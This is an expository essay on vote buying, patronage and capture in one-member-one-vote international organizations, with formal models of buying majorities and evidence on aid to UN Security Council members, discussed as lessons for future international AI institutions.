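# Capture and vote buying in international AI institutions where each member has one vote

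## Equal votes, vote buying and capture

Vote buying in an international organization means giving or promising a benefit to a voter, or to the state it represents, in return for a vote, an abstention or an absence. Capture means that an organization persistently serves one member, company or leader instead of its stated purpose. Both concerns come up most often about bodies that follow one-member-one-vote, which gives every member an equal vote whatever its size, wealth or contribution. Under that rule, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as that of the United States, whose economy was nearly half a million times larger, according to Natalie Lockwood's *International Vote Buying* (2013). The UN General Assembly votes this way, and it appoints the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Newer bodies, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025, also face the question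 of how to allocate votes.

### How an international organization reaches a decision

States usually create an international organization by treaty, and most such organizations have the same few parts. *International organizations and migrant health in Europe* describes a typical example, the World Health Organization (WHO), as of 2016. The WHO's 194 member states met once a year in an assembly, where each had one vote. The assembly approved the budget, appointed the Director-General, who heads the organization, and elected 34 members to a smaller council, the Executive Board. The board nominated the Director-General and set the assembly's agenda. A secretariat of about 8,000 permanent staff did the daily work. Members of such organizations pay dues, and many also make earmarked contributions, which are for a purpose the donor chooses.

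A campaign to buy the selection of a particular Director-General could seek the support of most of the 194 governments, or it could start with just 18 on the 34-seat board that makes the nomination.

An organization with equal votes normally decides by majority, but its rules may require a supermajority, such as two thirds or three quarters, for weightier matters. The result also depends on which members are counted. On what the UN Charter calls important questions, the General Assembly needs two thirds of the members "present and voting", so members that abstain or stay away are not counted. If all 193 members vote, a resolution needs 129 votes. If 40 abstain or stay away, it needs only 102 of the remaining 153. A proposal with 110 supporters therefore fails if every member votes but passes if 40 opponents abstain or stay away, which is why a buyer may pay for an absence. A careful buyer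 will look for pivotal votes, meaning votes that would change the result if cast differently.

Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually based on financial contribution or population. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in economic trouble, votes depend mainly on how much money each member contributes. The United States held 16.5 percent of the votes when James Vreeland reviewed the research in *Corrupting International Organizations* (2019). Changing the vote shares requires 85 percent of the votes, so the United States could block any change to them on its own.

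Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member objects, so every state formally has a veto. The legal scholar Ofer Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, doubts that the veto protects weak states much, because a small developing country that blocks a decision may suffer for it elsewhere and can face heavy pressure to conform.

International organizations have no obvious default voting rule. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, estimates that after the Second World War around 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted votes. Requiring a larger majority slows decisions, because more states must agree, but leaves fewer states on the losing side of decisions they strongly oppose. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International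 Organizations*, survey the major systems and find each unsatisfactory in some way, roughly because of this tradeoff. Some organizations compromise with a double majority, which requires a majority in each of two groups or by each of two counts.

### The case for equal votes

The legal argument for equal votes starts from sovereign equality, the principle on which Article 2(1) of the UN Charter founds the organization. Koskenniemi and Kari explain in *Sovereign equality* that being a state meant being subordinate to no other entity, and that all states are alike in that respect. Equal votes do not follow directly from this. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant", but Lockwood points out that he meant only that the same law binds large and small states. Equal participation came later, in the conferences of the nineteenth century and above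 all at The Hague in 1899 and 1907. The London *Times* called the notion "a fiction, and a very absurd fiction at that". States also long decided by unanimity, so equal votes could not bind a state against its will. Majority voting changed that, and many lawyers of the 1940s and 1950s saw it as an affront to sovereignty.

A more practical argument for equal votes rests on legitimacy. According to *Small States and the ‘Throughput’ Legitimacy of International Organisations*, new states sought UN recognition to affirm their sovereignty, and an equal vote was part of what they gained. The same work records the skeptical view, common for much of the twentieth century, that a "club" of rich states wrote the rules while most members looked on. *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness* suggests that the great powers may have accepted equal votes in the Assembly to keep it weak beside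 the Security Council, where they held vetoes. If so, equal votes were easy to concede because the Assembly could mostly only advise.

The strongest argument for equal votes seems to be that they protect weak states. Powerful states already shape international rules through money, expertise and threats, and equal votes are one of the few things that counter that influence. However, equal votes for states treat people unequally, since China has over forty thousand times the population of San Marino. Weighting votes by population would fix this, but in practice states that want more votes usually base their claim on money. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring quarrel in which rich states demand more power because they contribute more, and poor states reply by appealing to sovereign equality. Weak states also want a way out when a majority can bind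 them. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports exit clauses in 57 percent of organizations that decide by majority with equal votes, compared with 41 percent of those that require unanimity.

A long-standing worry about equal votes is that a small state's vote is cheap to buy. A given sum is worth more to a poor government than to a rich one. Equal voting also gives small states a full vote on many questions they hardly care about, so they lose little by selling. Eldar notes that, in exchange for a vote, great powers can steer aid they already give, help with an IMF or World Bank loan, or offer their own vote on another issue.

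Lockwood is less sure that selling votes harms the seller. Landlocked Chad gives up very little if it sells its vote on a declaration about the ocean floor, and some Pacific island states have supported their economies by routinely selling votes. But a leader short of cash gets the aid this year, while the rule that the vote helped to pass may take decades to affect the country. A government with no AI industry might easily assume it can spare its vote on AI rules, and turn out to be wrong.

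### Bargains, purchases, patronage and capture

States bargain constantly, and hardly anyone objects. The United States slowed NATO's expansion, arguably in return for Russian help over Iran, and nobody prosecutes such deals. Vote trading, or logrolling, is a similar kind of bargaining, in which one state supports another's proposal or candidate in return for a vote on a different matter. UN delegates told a monitoring group that such swaps were "usual business" in elections to the Security Council and the Human Rights Council.

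In vote buying, a member gives its vote in return for money or some other benefit, rather than for another vote. Iran allegedly promised the Solomon Islands $200,000 in 2008 for votes against Israel in the General Assembly. Eldar also counts threats to cut off aid as vote buying, reasoning that the continued aid is then the payment. A state or company can also influence votes through membership packing, which means recruiting new members to a body so that they vote with the recruiter. Both supporters and opponents of whaling have recruited hard for the International Whaling Commission.

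Patronage is leaders' use of a body's own money, posts or favors to win support from the members who elect them. A notorious case at the WHO involved Hiroshi Nakajima of Japan, its Director-General from 1988. In January 1993 the Executive Board renominated him by 18 votes to 13 over the candidate backed by Britain, the United States and most European countries. The journalist Michael Sheridan, in *World health chief faces fraud inquiry*, reported evidence that some who voted for Nakajima had received lucrative WHO contracts. Outside auditors counted 65 contracts in the six months before the election, according to Down To Earth's *The battle is won, but who won the war?*, and later criticized how the organization had awarded contracts to people in a position to help. Critics separately accused the Japanese government of threats and vote buying, which Tokyo denied. Contracts from the WHO's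 own funds are patronage, while a trade threat from Tokyo, if it happened, was pressure by a state. By 2016 the WHO had adopted a code of conduct and electronic voting for the next leadership race, according to *Public health round-up* (2016).

A single bought vote does not amount to capture, and an institution can be captured without anyone buying votes. The best-studied case that comes close is the IMF, where votes are weighted. Vreeland reviews a comparison of two financial crises. The United States wanted a larger bailout than Japan did for Mexico in 1995 and a smaller one for East Asia in 1997, and the American view won both times. A similar pattern appears in a study of Egypt. IMF lending terms followed American wishes over the staff's advice in 1987 and 1991, when Washington was anxious about a key ally, and followed the staff's advice in 1993 and 1996, when it was less anxious. Even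 at the IMF the capture is partial, because in many cases the board accepts what the staff recommends. Still, weighted votes may not prevent capture, because the largest shareholder already has influence and does not need to buy it.

Scholars disagree about how much harm vote buying does. Alexander Gillespie, a legal scholar, wants to ban it as corruption. Eldar defends much of it, distinguishing two kinds of decision. In a preference-decision, such as a trade deal, each state may properly vote for its own interest, and trading lets a state that cares a great deal get its way by compensating one that does not. In a judgment-decision, such as the Security Council's decision whether to authorize force, states owe a duty to the common good, and buying votes can produce a worse answer for everybody. It can also produce a better one, if the buyer pays off a selfish minority that is blocking something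 useful. Lockwood replies that Eldar assumes someone can identify the good outcome independently of the vote. Lockwood argues that vote buying does the most damage where agreed standards are supposed to govern the choice, because the reasons no longer determine the result. Choosing scientists to assess AI risks is surely a decision of that sort, unlike choosing the location of a headquarters.

### Who pays, who is paid, and what the law forbids

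A state can buy votes with aid, loans, debt relief or trade favors. A company has no vote in a body of states, so it has to work through a government or individual delegates. Vreeland cites research by Malik and Stone, who found that the World Bank paid out loans faster where large American and Japanese multinationals had invested heavily and had ties to the project's contractors. This is evidence that the companies had influence, but not that they bought it. An organization's incumbent leader can buy votes most cheaply, because the organization's budget covers the cost.

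Whether buying a vote is illegal depends less on who pays than on who receives the money. If a foreign government pays $200,000 into the personal account of the Solomon Islands' delegate for the islands' vote, that is bribery under both domestic and international law. If the same sum goes to the islands' treasury, Lockwood could find no general rule of international law against it as of 2013. Neither the UN Charter nor the rules of procedure of the Assembly and the Security Council mention vote buying, and the UN Convention against Corruption of 2003 covers the conduct of individuals. A lawyer might invoke the general duty of good faith, but the International Court of Justice has held that good faith creates no obligation where none otherwise exists. The doctrine of abuse of rights might be a stronger argument, but by 2013 nobody had used it against vote buying before that court. Lockwood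 also observed that no group of states had ever formed to oppose the practice, since rich and poor governments both benefit from it.

The distinction rests on agency. A delegate votes on behalf of a country, so one who personally takes money for the vote cheats that country. When the treasury takes the money, the country itself has made the bargain, at least in theory. Eldar points out that this reasoning is weak for an unaccountable government, which can share the proceeds among its own elite and so turn a payment to the state into an indirect payment to individuals.

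In sports, votes can also be bought from national federations. A federation is a private body, so whether selling its vote is a crime depends on how far a country's bribery law extends beyond public office. The main American federal bribery statute concerns public officials, while German law also covers business agents and French law also covers anyone in a management position.

### Why use sport and the UN as evidence for AI bodies?

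Most international bodies that deal with AI are too young to have much of a voting record, so the evidence has to come from older institutions. LawAI's literature review *International AI Institutions* collected 49 proposals for new AI bodies modeled on existing ones. It left open whether such bodies should decide by consensus or simple majority, and warned that analogies with organizations several decades old can underestimate how much global governance has changed. UN bodies are the closer match because the governments that vote in them would also vote on AI. Sports federations such as football's FIFA also give each national member one vote, and they have a wealthy central organization and an elected president. Criminal investigations have exposed their payments in more detail than is usually available for diplomacy. But FIFA is a private association under Swiss law. Police can arrest its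 officials, sponsors can withdraw, and the Swiss legislature can change the laws that govern it. No prosecutor can charge a sovereign state with selling its vote, and a state that builds frontier AI can leave an organization it dislikes and keep building. Sport is therefore a better guide to how patronage wins elections than to how outsiders might stop it.

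## What it costs to buy a majority

Economists and political scientists have estimated the price of a majority with simple models in which each committee member votes yes or no and one or two buyers offer money for votes. Real diplomacy is much more complicated, but the models help explain why a large majority can cost less than a narrow one and why a buyer can sometimes win a decision for almost nothing.

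### One buyer

Suppose a buyer wants a seven-member body to pass a proposal by simple majority, which takes four votes. Two members already support it, and the other five would switch for payments of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12. The buyer pays the two cheapest members a total of 3 and wins. Supporters get nothing because they would vote yes anyway, and the other three opponents get nothing because their votes cost more. A member's price covers everything it would lose by switching, including trouble with allies or with voters at home. Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, finds that a buyer who can set a separate price for each member pays most to those who are slightly opposed.

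Members selling their votes have little bargaining power because the buyer can replace them. A member that would accept 2 might hold out for 3, but if it asks for more than 4, the buyer will go to the next member instead.

Paying opponents to stay away can be cheaper than paying them to switch. If a General Assembly resolution needs two thirds and has 110 supporters and 83 opponents, it passes if 19 opponents switch sides or 28 stay away. The 28 absences may well cost less, since a government that misses a vote has less to explain than one that changes sides. Under a simple majority of those present and voting, it takes two absences to match one switch.

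Equal votes also mean that a majority of members can represent a small share of the world's population. By the UN's population estimates for 2024, the 97 least populous of its 193 members, a bare majority, have about 280 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 3.4 percent. The 129 least populous, enough for a two-thirds majority even if every member votes, have about 710 million, or under 9 percent. A gift of $10 per inhabitant to all 97 states would cost about $2.8 billion. The same gift per inhabitant to India would cost more than $14 billion and could win only one vote.

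A real majority is unlikely to look like this. The 97 include Norway, Qatar, Singapore and Switzerland, which no aid package could win over, and small states often disagree with each other. Population is only a rough guide to price, since a small rich state can easily cost more to win over than a large poor one.

### A rival buyer

A proposal usually has opponents, who may pay to defeat it. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) model a contest in which the buyer makes its offers and a rival then gets one chance to break up the buyer's coalition. They argue that the buyer would rarely stop at the smallest winning majority, although earlier theories had mostly assumed it would.

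Suppose a buyer wants a majority of three voters to pass a proposal, and a rival will spend up to 10 to defeat it. The voters don't care how they vote, so each takes the higher offer and stays with the buyer if the offers are equal. If the buyer pays only two voters, the rival needs to win back just one and can offer that voter the full 10. The buyer must therefore pay each of the two 10, for a total of 20. If the buyer pays all three, the rival has to win back two, so any two voters must receive at least 10 between them. Paying each voter 5 is enough, for a total of 15. The buyer therefore spends less by paying for one more vote than the majority requires.

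*Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2008) gives the general formula. In a body with an odd number of members, *n*, the rival must win back (*n* + 1)/2 of them. The buyer gives each member the rival's budget divided by that number, spending 2*n*/(*n* + 1) times the rival's budget in total. The multiple is 1.5 for three voters and 1.99 for 193, so the buyer could hold the whole General Assembly against a rival with a budget of 10 by spending 19.9, or about 0.1 per member. Holding a bare majority of 97 would cost 970, because the rival could spend its whole budget on any one of them.

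A two-thirds rule raises the price by about half. The rival could then block the proposal with 65 votes, so the buyer would have to spend nearly three times the rival's budget.

In this model, if the buyer can afford the multiple, the rival sees that it cannot win and pays nothing. If the buyer cannot afford the multiple, it makes no offers. A lopsided vote is therefore not good evidence that nobody paid.

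The result changes when voters mind voting for the proposal, because each extra vote then costs something in itself. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, work through cases with seven voters and offers in whole numbers:

| What each voter loses by voting yes | Rival's budget | Votes the buyer should buy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 7 | 25 |
| 19.5 | 12 | 4 | 128 |
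| 0.5 | 60 | 7 | 109 |
| 19.5 | 60 | 6 | 238 |

When voters lose 19.5 and the rival has 12, the buyer does best with a bare majority of four, because compensating a fifth voter would cost more than it saved on the others. Against a rival with 60, it does best with six. On these numbers, a buyer should pay the whole membership when few members care about the subject, and only a narrow majority when members are opposed and the rival is weak.

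Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that Groseclose and Snyder had given an incorrect condition for when bare majorities form. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, acknowledged the error and added an assumption that corrects it. The correction does not affect the example with three voters.

A more serious objection comes from the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, who saw no reason why one side should have to make its offers first. If both sides make offers at once, the rival can't see which voters are cheapest to win back, so the buyer can spend less and accept a small risk of losing. Fehrler and Schneider calculate the difference for three nearly indifferent voters and a rival with a budget of 2. A buyer who moves first spends 5 and is sure to win. With simultaneous offers, the buyer spends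 2.25 on average, less than half as much, and still wins at least 96 percent of the time.

They also tested the theory on 162 students in Zurich, who played the buyers while a computer cast the votes. As predicted, the students bought more than bare majorities, and they bought fewer votes when the voters leaned against the proposal. But the number and size of their offers often differed from the predictions, and when winning was expensive, about a third of those moving first offered nothing. The predictions were less accurate when the buyers made their offers simultaneously, though most of the broad patterns held. The experiment is decent evidence that people understand the buyer's side of the problem, but it can't show how governments respond to offers, because the voters were programmed to take the best deal.

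### Paying only for a pivotal vote

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, voters care about how they vote, whatever the result. Voters who care only about the result can be far cheaper to buy. *Bribing Voters*, a 2004 working paper by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that was published in a journal in 2007, gives an example. A developer wants to buy a green area that three neighbors own together, at a very low price. The sale needs two yes votes, and it would cost each neighbor the equivalent of 100. The developer promises each neighbor a penny for voting yes, plus 100 if that neighbor's vote turns out to be pivotal.

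Each neighbor then does better by voting yes, however the other two vote. If the other two vote the same way, the neighbor's vote doesn't change the outcome, and a yes vote earns a penny. If they split, a yes vote causes the sale, but the 100 makes up for the loss and the neighbor still gets the penny. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is pivotal. The developer pays three pennies for a decision that costs the neighbors 300, whereas a sole owner would have held out for 100.

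The neighbors can't prevent this by talking it over, because each of them still gains by voting yes, whatever the others have promised. The method works for a body of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity. In the General Assembly, a buyer would need to make the offer to 98 members, one more than a simple majority.

For this to work, the buyer must be able to see how each member voted, or it can't tell whose vote was pivotal. The members must also believe the large promises, even though the buyer expects never to pay them. If exactly 97 members of the General Assembly voted yes, all 97 would be pivotal and the buyer would owe them all. Dal Bó assumes the buyer can commit, and suggests that a corporation dealing with one legislature after another might keep its word to protect its reputation. A large aid donor would have a similar reason. Finally, the members must care about the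 result and not about the act of voting, and they must be unable to make binding agreements with each other.

If any of these conditions fails, the price rises. If the developer offered a fixed sum for any yes vote, she would have to compensate two neighbors in full, which would cost 200. The cost is the same under a secret ballot if she can pay only according to the result. Under unanimity every vote is pivotal, so she would have to pay all three neighbors, or 300. If each neighbor also lost 50 just by voting yes, perhaps because friends would find out, she would have to cover that loss for all three, or 150. If the neighbors could fine each other for voting yes, they could raise the price as high as they liked. A second buyer also ends free capture, although Dal Bó notes that free capture can survive if entering the contest costs the rival even a little.

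Dal Bó also considers letting the committee switch to unanimity before it votes on the sale. If any one neighbor can demand the switch, the developer again has to compensate everybody. If the switch itself requires all three votes, she can pay one neighbor 100 to block it. Letting every member demand unanimity would protect the committee, but any member could then block good proposals.

An offer as complicated as the developer's would be awkward to make through diplomatic channels, and Dal Bó concedes that such offers may invite argument. But *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) shows that a buyer can exploit the same weakness with simple offers. In its example, each of three members would lose between 0 and 1 if the proposal passed, and only the member knows how much. To be sure of success by bribing two of them, the buyer must pay up to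 1 each, or 2 in total. Bribing all three costs just over 8/9 in total.

The saving comes from each member's doubt about whether its vote will matter. Suppose every member votes yes if its loss is below some level *v*. A member's vote is pivotal only if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which happens with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose loss is exactly *v* therefore expects to lose 2*v*²(1 − *v*) by voting yes. This expected loss peaks at 8/27, when *v* is two thirds, so offering each member slightly more than 8/27 is enough. More generally, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about one and a half times as many members as the votes required, or every member if the body is too small for that. For a simple majority in the General Assembly, that would be at least 145 offers.

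How much of this applies to votes between states depends on what the states care about. Most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government may care less about whether one passes than about how its vote looks to allies and to people at home. A buyer has to compensate each government for any harm to its image, even if its vote isn't pivotal. Governments may care more about the outcome when a rule is binding. A government might dislike a proposed rule on AI exports, assume it will pass anyway, and take a modest payment to vote for it. If enough governments reason this way, the rule passes even though most of them oppose it.

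There is little direct evidence that buyers use pivotal offers. Dal Bó suggests that cheap capture may explain why some American interest groups get favors worth far more than they spend on politics, by one estimate about 10,000 times as much. But the groups may have won those favors for reasons that have little to do with their spending.

### Why court members with little voting power?

In a body with weighted votes or vetoes, some votes are worth more than others. The Shapley-Shubik index is a standard way to measure the difference. When members join a coalition one at a time, the one that turns it from losing to winning is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal. If 193 members have equal votes, each has an index of 1/193, or about 0.5 percent.

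The UN Security Council has five permanent members with vetoes and ten elected members who serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes and the approval of all five permanent members. If members join in support in random order, an elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth and all five permanent members are among the eight before it. The chance of coming ninth is 1 in 15, and the chance that the eight before it then include all five permanent members is 84 in 3,003, or about 2.8 percent. An elected member is therefore pivotal just under 0.19 percent of the time. By this measure, the ten elected members together have less than 2 percent of the power, and each permanent member has 19.6 percent.

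These match the political scientist Barry O'Neill's figures, which *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker 2006) cites as a reason to doubt that elected members are worth bribing. O'Neill's *Power and Satisfaction in the United Nations Security Council* (1996) also calculates a version that allows for likely alliances, based on how states vote in the General Assembly. In that version, veto holders with unusual positions, such as China, are especially powerful, and states without vetoes still have almost no power. Yet powerful states seem to court elected members. Kuziemko and Werker find that American aid rises when a country joins the council, and *UN Security Council membership* (Smith and Vreeland 2023) describes wider research on such financial favors.

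One explanation is that the index treats every order of joining as equally likely, but a buyer can usually predict fairly well what the permanent members will do. If all five are willing to let a resolution pass, it still needs the votes of four of the ten elected members. Each elected member then holds a tenth of the remaining power.

A second explanation is that power and price are different things. Le Breton and Zaporozhets apply the rival-buyer model to the council. Suppose again that the rival has 10 to spend, and can stop a resolution by winning over one permanent member or seven elected ones. The buyer must therefore give each permanent member 10 and each elected member about 1.4, or about 64 in total. A permanent member's vote costs seven times as much as an elected member's, though it scores more than a hundred times as high on the index. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012),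 in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, likewise find little connection between vote prices and power indices when voters care about the result rather than how they themselves vote.

The price also depends on what the buyer wants. In this model, a buyer trying to block a resolution only has to keep one permanent member from accepting the rival's offers, and has no reason to pay the elected members. In practice, a permanent member may not want to be seen using its veto. It can abstain, which by long custom does not count as a veto, and persuade six other members not to vote in favor. The resolution then gets at most eight votes and fails.

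## Aid to countries that hold a Security Council seat

The clearest evidence that money goes to governments with important votes comes from the UN Security Council. The council does not give its members equal votes, since its five permanent members have vetoes. But its ten elected seats resemble those on the small councils that many equal-vote organizations choose from among their members, such as the WHO's Executive Board. In both, a few governments gain an important vote for a few years and then lose it. The findings therefore apply best to councils of that kind, and less well to an assembly of 193 states, where each vote matters much less.

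### Council seats as a natural experiment

It is hard to tell from ordinary aid records whether a donor buys votes, because donors give more to friendly countries, which tend to vote with them anyway. Security Council membership comes fairly close to an ideal experiment, in which valuable votes would be assigned at random and the aid then tracked. Elected members serve two years and can't run again immediately, so a country's extra influence ends on a date unrelated to its relations with donors. Election is not random, since regional powers such as Brazil serve more often than countries such as Laos. But governments start campaigning years ahead and can't know what the council will be dealing with once they join. Kuziemko and Werker point out that Cameroon and Angola could not have known they would hold seats when the United States sought support for invading Iraq.

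Kuziemko and Werker used American records from 1946 to 2001, combining economic and military aid, both loans and grants. They included only developing countries and left out China, which has a permanent seat. They compared each country's aid in its years on the council with its own aid in other years, after allowing for worldwide yearly changes and regional trends. The result therefore can't arise just because countries that always receive a lot of aid are elected often.

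On average, American aid was 59 percent higher while a country held a seat, or about $16 million a year for a typical developing country. Development aid from UN agencies, for which records start in 1960, was 8 percent higher, or about $1 million. The margin of error around the 59 percent runs from about zero to about 150 percent, and the 8 percent could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that a Council seat brings in aid is stronger when Kuziemko and Werker group years by news coverage. They counted the *New York Times* articles in each year that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council, and sorted the years into three groups. In the years with the least coverage, members received essentially no extra American aid. In the middle group they received somewhat more, but the increase was not statistically significant. In the years with the most coverage, which include the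 Korean War and the 1991 Gulf War, American aid to members rose by nearly 170 percent, or about $45 million, and UN aid rose by 53 percent, or about $8 million. No government could have timed its candidacy to coincide with a crisis, so the kind of country that wins election can't easily explain the difference. If other elected councils work the same way, members would receive hardly any extra money during routine business but could receive a lot when a rare decision is contested.

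The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Kuziemko and Werker measured aid on a logarithmic scale, which treats a move from no aid to a little aid as a very large increase. When they dropped the years in which a country received no American aid, the gain in busy years fell from about 170 percent to about 40 percent. Members in quiet years then received about 40 percent less than usual, which is hard to explain if a seat can only increase aid. The gap between busy and quiet years is large with or without the dropped years.

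### Bribery or something more innocent?

Aid could rise with a seat even if nobody were buying votes. The seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or the country might be building closer ties abroad that win it both a seat and more aid. Kuziemko and Werker used the timing of the aid to test these explanations against bribery. If closer ties were responsible, aid should already be rising before the election. If donors had learned about a country's needs, the extra aid should continue for a while after the country left the council.

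The table shows how far aid departed from a country's normal level in each year, converted from Kuziemko and Werker's logarithmic estimates.

| Year | American aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after leaving | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after leaving | +16% | +4% |

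UN aid rises and falls a little later than American aid, probably because the UN figures record money paid out and the American figures record money authorized. Most of the yearly estimates are individually uncertain, but the American pattern is clear when Kuziemko and Werker combine them. American aid ran about 73 percent above normal from the election year to the end of the term, compared with about 5 percent above normal in the three years before and the three years after. Chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred.

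This is good evidence against closer ties as the explanation, since aid did not rise in the year before the election. It is weaker evidence against attention as the explanation. A busy council probably draws more attention to its members, and donors might forget a country as soon as it leaves, so attention could produce much the same pattern as bribery.

Even if bribery is the right explanation, the design shows only that aid changes when a country gains or loses a seat, not that the aid changed any particular vote. Nobody can observe how a government would have voted without the aid. Sponsors also usually know each member's position before they call a vote, which may be why most resolutions pass unanimously. The 2003 resolution to authorize the invasion of Iraq never came to a vote. An increase in aid could therefore be payment for a vote, a reward for one the country would have cast anyway,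 or a way to build goodwill in case a vote comes up.

### Aid through UNICEF

The rise in UN aid needs a separate explanation, because the Security Council doesn't control the budgets of the UN's aid agencies. Among the five agencies that gave the most, Kuziemko and Werker found a clear effect only at UNICEF, the children's agency. Its aid to council members rose by 63 percent in busy years but didn't rise notably in quiet ones.

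UNICEF is also the agency over which the United States has had the most influence. Every executive director from 1947 until the research was done was American, and the agency consulted the State Department on some of its policies. In 1995 Senator Jesse Helms, a fierce critic of the UN, recommended ending or greatly reducing American funding for every UN organization except UNICEF. Kuziemko and Werker conclude that the United States probably used UNICEF, alongside its own aid, to court council members.

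Kuziemko and Werker do not accuse Washington of spending other countries' money. Donors earmark some of their contributions to UNICEF, so the United States may have directed only its own. The evidence that UNICEF played a special role is also weaker than it first appears. The UN Development Programme, which Americans led until 1999, showed a smaller rise of about 25 percent in the Council's busy years, but the estimates for all five agencies are imprecise enough that the real difference between it and UNICEF could be small.

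### Yemen's vote and loans from the IMF

Donors can also punish members for their votes. In November 1990 the council voted on whether to authorize force against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait. Twelve members voted in favor, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland 2008) repeats a 1992 account in which the American secretary of state, James Baker, passed Yemen's ambassador a note: "That is the most expensive vote you have ever cast." The United States then cut all of its $70 million in aid to Yemen, which received no IMF program for six years though it badly needed one. The United States could not punish Cuba in the same way, because Cuba received no American aid and had left the IMF in 1964.

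Yemen's loss of aid is one of the few cases where a payment or cut followed a single recorded vote so closely. It doesn't show that the threat worked, since Yemen voted no. Any effect would have been on other governments that saw what happened to Yemen, and no one can measure that directly.

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland studied whether the IMF regularly treated council members better. The United States and its richest allies hold a large share of IMF votes, and lending through the IMF has some advantages over direct aid as a way to win favor. Other shareholders bear part of the cost, and the IMF pays in installments, which its board can stop if the borrower misbehaves. A loan from an international lender also looks less like a bribe, which can matter to the borrowing government as much as to the donor.

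Their data cover 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries took part in IMF programs in 34 percent of the years they were on the council and 28 percent of the years they were off it. Among low- and middle-income countries, the gap was more than ten percentage points. Across all countries, the gap shrank to about four points when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries, but it remained under many combinations of control variables. Council members' programs also had fewer conditions attached, though their loans were no larger than other countries'.

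During the Cold War, the IMF effect appeared only among countries outside both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. That fits vote buying, since members of the two alliances would mostly have voted with their own side whatever the IMF did. Unlike the effect on American aid, however, the IMF effect did not grow in busy years, which fits vote buying less well. Dreher and colleagues suggest that the large shareholders like council members to owe them favors in case something important comes up. If so, it makes sense for them to arrange a program before anyone knows whether the term will be eventful.

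Some individual cases are suspicious but hard to check. According to the journalist John Pilger, Zimbabwe failed to support one resolution against Iraq while it had an IMF loan. The IMF reportedly threatened new conditions, and Zimbabwe then supported eleven other resolutions. When the *Washington Post* asked the IMF about several such cases in 2006, a spokesman called the evidence "anecdotal and circumstantial".

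The World Bank shows a similar pattern. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that council members received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans. At both the IMF and the World Bank, a seat seems to have made loans easier to get but not bigger. This may be because the lenders' rules limit how far shareholders can influence a decision, an explanation the researchers raise for the IMF.

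### Who gets rewarded, and through which channel

All of this research looked at which countries held a seat, without looking at how they voted. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues collected every member's votes on 2,530 council decisions between 1946 and 2015, including resolutions that failed, and matched the votes to aid and loans from 1960 onward.

They divided council members into two groups, those that never voted against the United States in a given year and those that did so at least once. About half of cases fell into the first group, since most resolutions pass easily. Members in the first group received about 42 percent more American aid, and about 51 percent more from the IMF and from the World Bank, than they did off the council. Members in the second group got no detectable increase from any of the three. The difference between the groups is statistically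 clear for American aid and the IMF, but not for the World Bank.

The IMF figure may not conflict with the earlier finding that council members' loans were no larger. The newer data count years without a loan as zero, so an increase in total lending could come from more loans rather than bigger ones.

These results also weaken the explanation that a seat merely reminds donors that a country is poor, since the extra money should not then depend on how the country voted. Growing friendliness toward Washington could still explain both a government's votes and its extra aid. The researchers partly address this by controlling for how similarly each country voted to the United States in the General Assembly, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out other unmeasured causes.

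Their larger aim was to explain why some rewards come directly from the United States and others through international lenders. They call their answer the "dirty work" hypothesis, after the economist Roland Vaubel's 1986 argument that governments pass unpopular tasks to international organizations. American voters and politicians rarely object to aid for a friendly country, but aid to a hostile one gives the president's opponents something to attack. A loan to that country from the IMF or World Bank is much harder to trace to the White House. The hostile country's government may also prefer the indirect route if its own public would be angry about a deal with Washington.

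Dreher and colleagues estimated how politically close each country was to the United States before it joined the council, mainly by how often the two voted alike in the General Assembly. Close allies that voted with the United States on the council received more American aid, but no more money from the IMF and World Bank. More distant countries that voted with the United States received more from the IMF and World Bank, but no more American aid. Members that voted against the United States received neither increase.

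The researchers ran the same analysis on two lenders where the United States has little or no influence, the Islamic Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Neither gave extra money to council members that voted with Washington. The earlier result is therefore less likely to come from something that would make any lender more generous, such as a borrower's sudden need for money.

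Bangladesh fits the theory well. In 1979, its first year on the council, Bangladesh was voting against the United States more often in the General Assembly, and American aid to the country fell. IMF commitments rose from zero to $85 million that year and $400 million the next. In December 1979 Bangladesh voted for a resolution calling on Iran to release its American hostages. Tanzania's case can easily be made to fit different theories. Its first IMF program began in 1975, the year it joined the council, and the earlier IMF research treats this as a sign of vote buying through the IMF. Dreher, Lang and colleagues count Tanzania as friendly to the United States and point out that the IMF loan was only about $10 million, while American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million.

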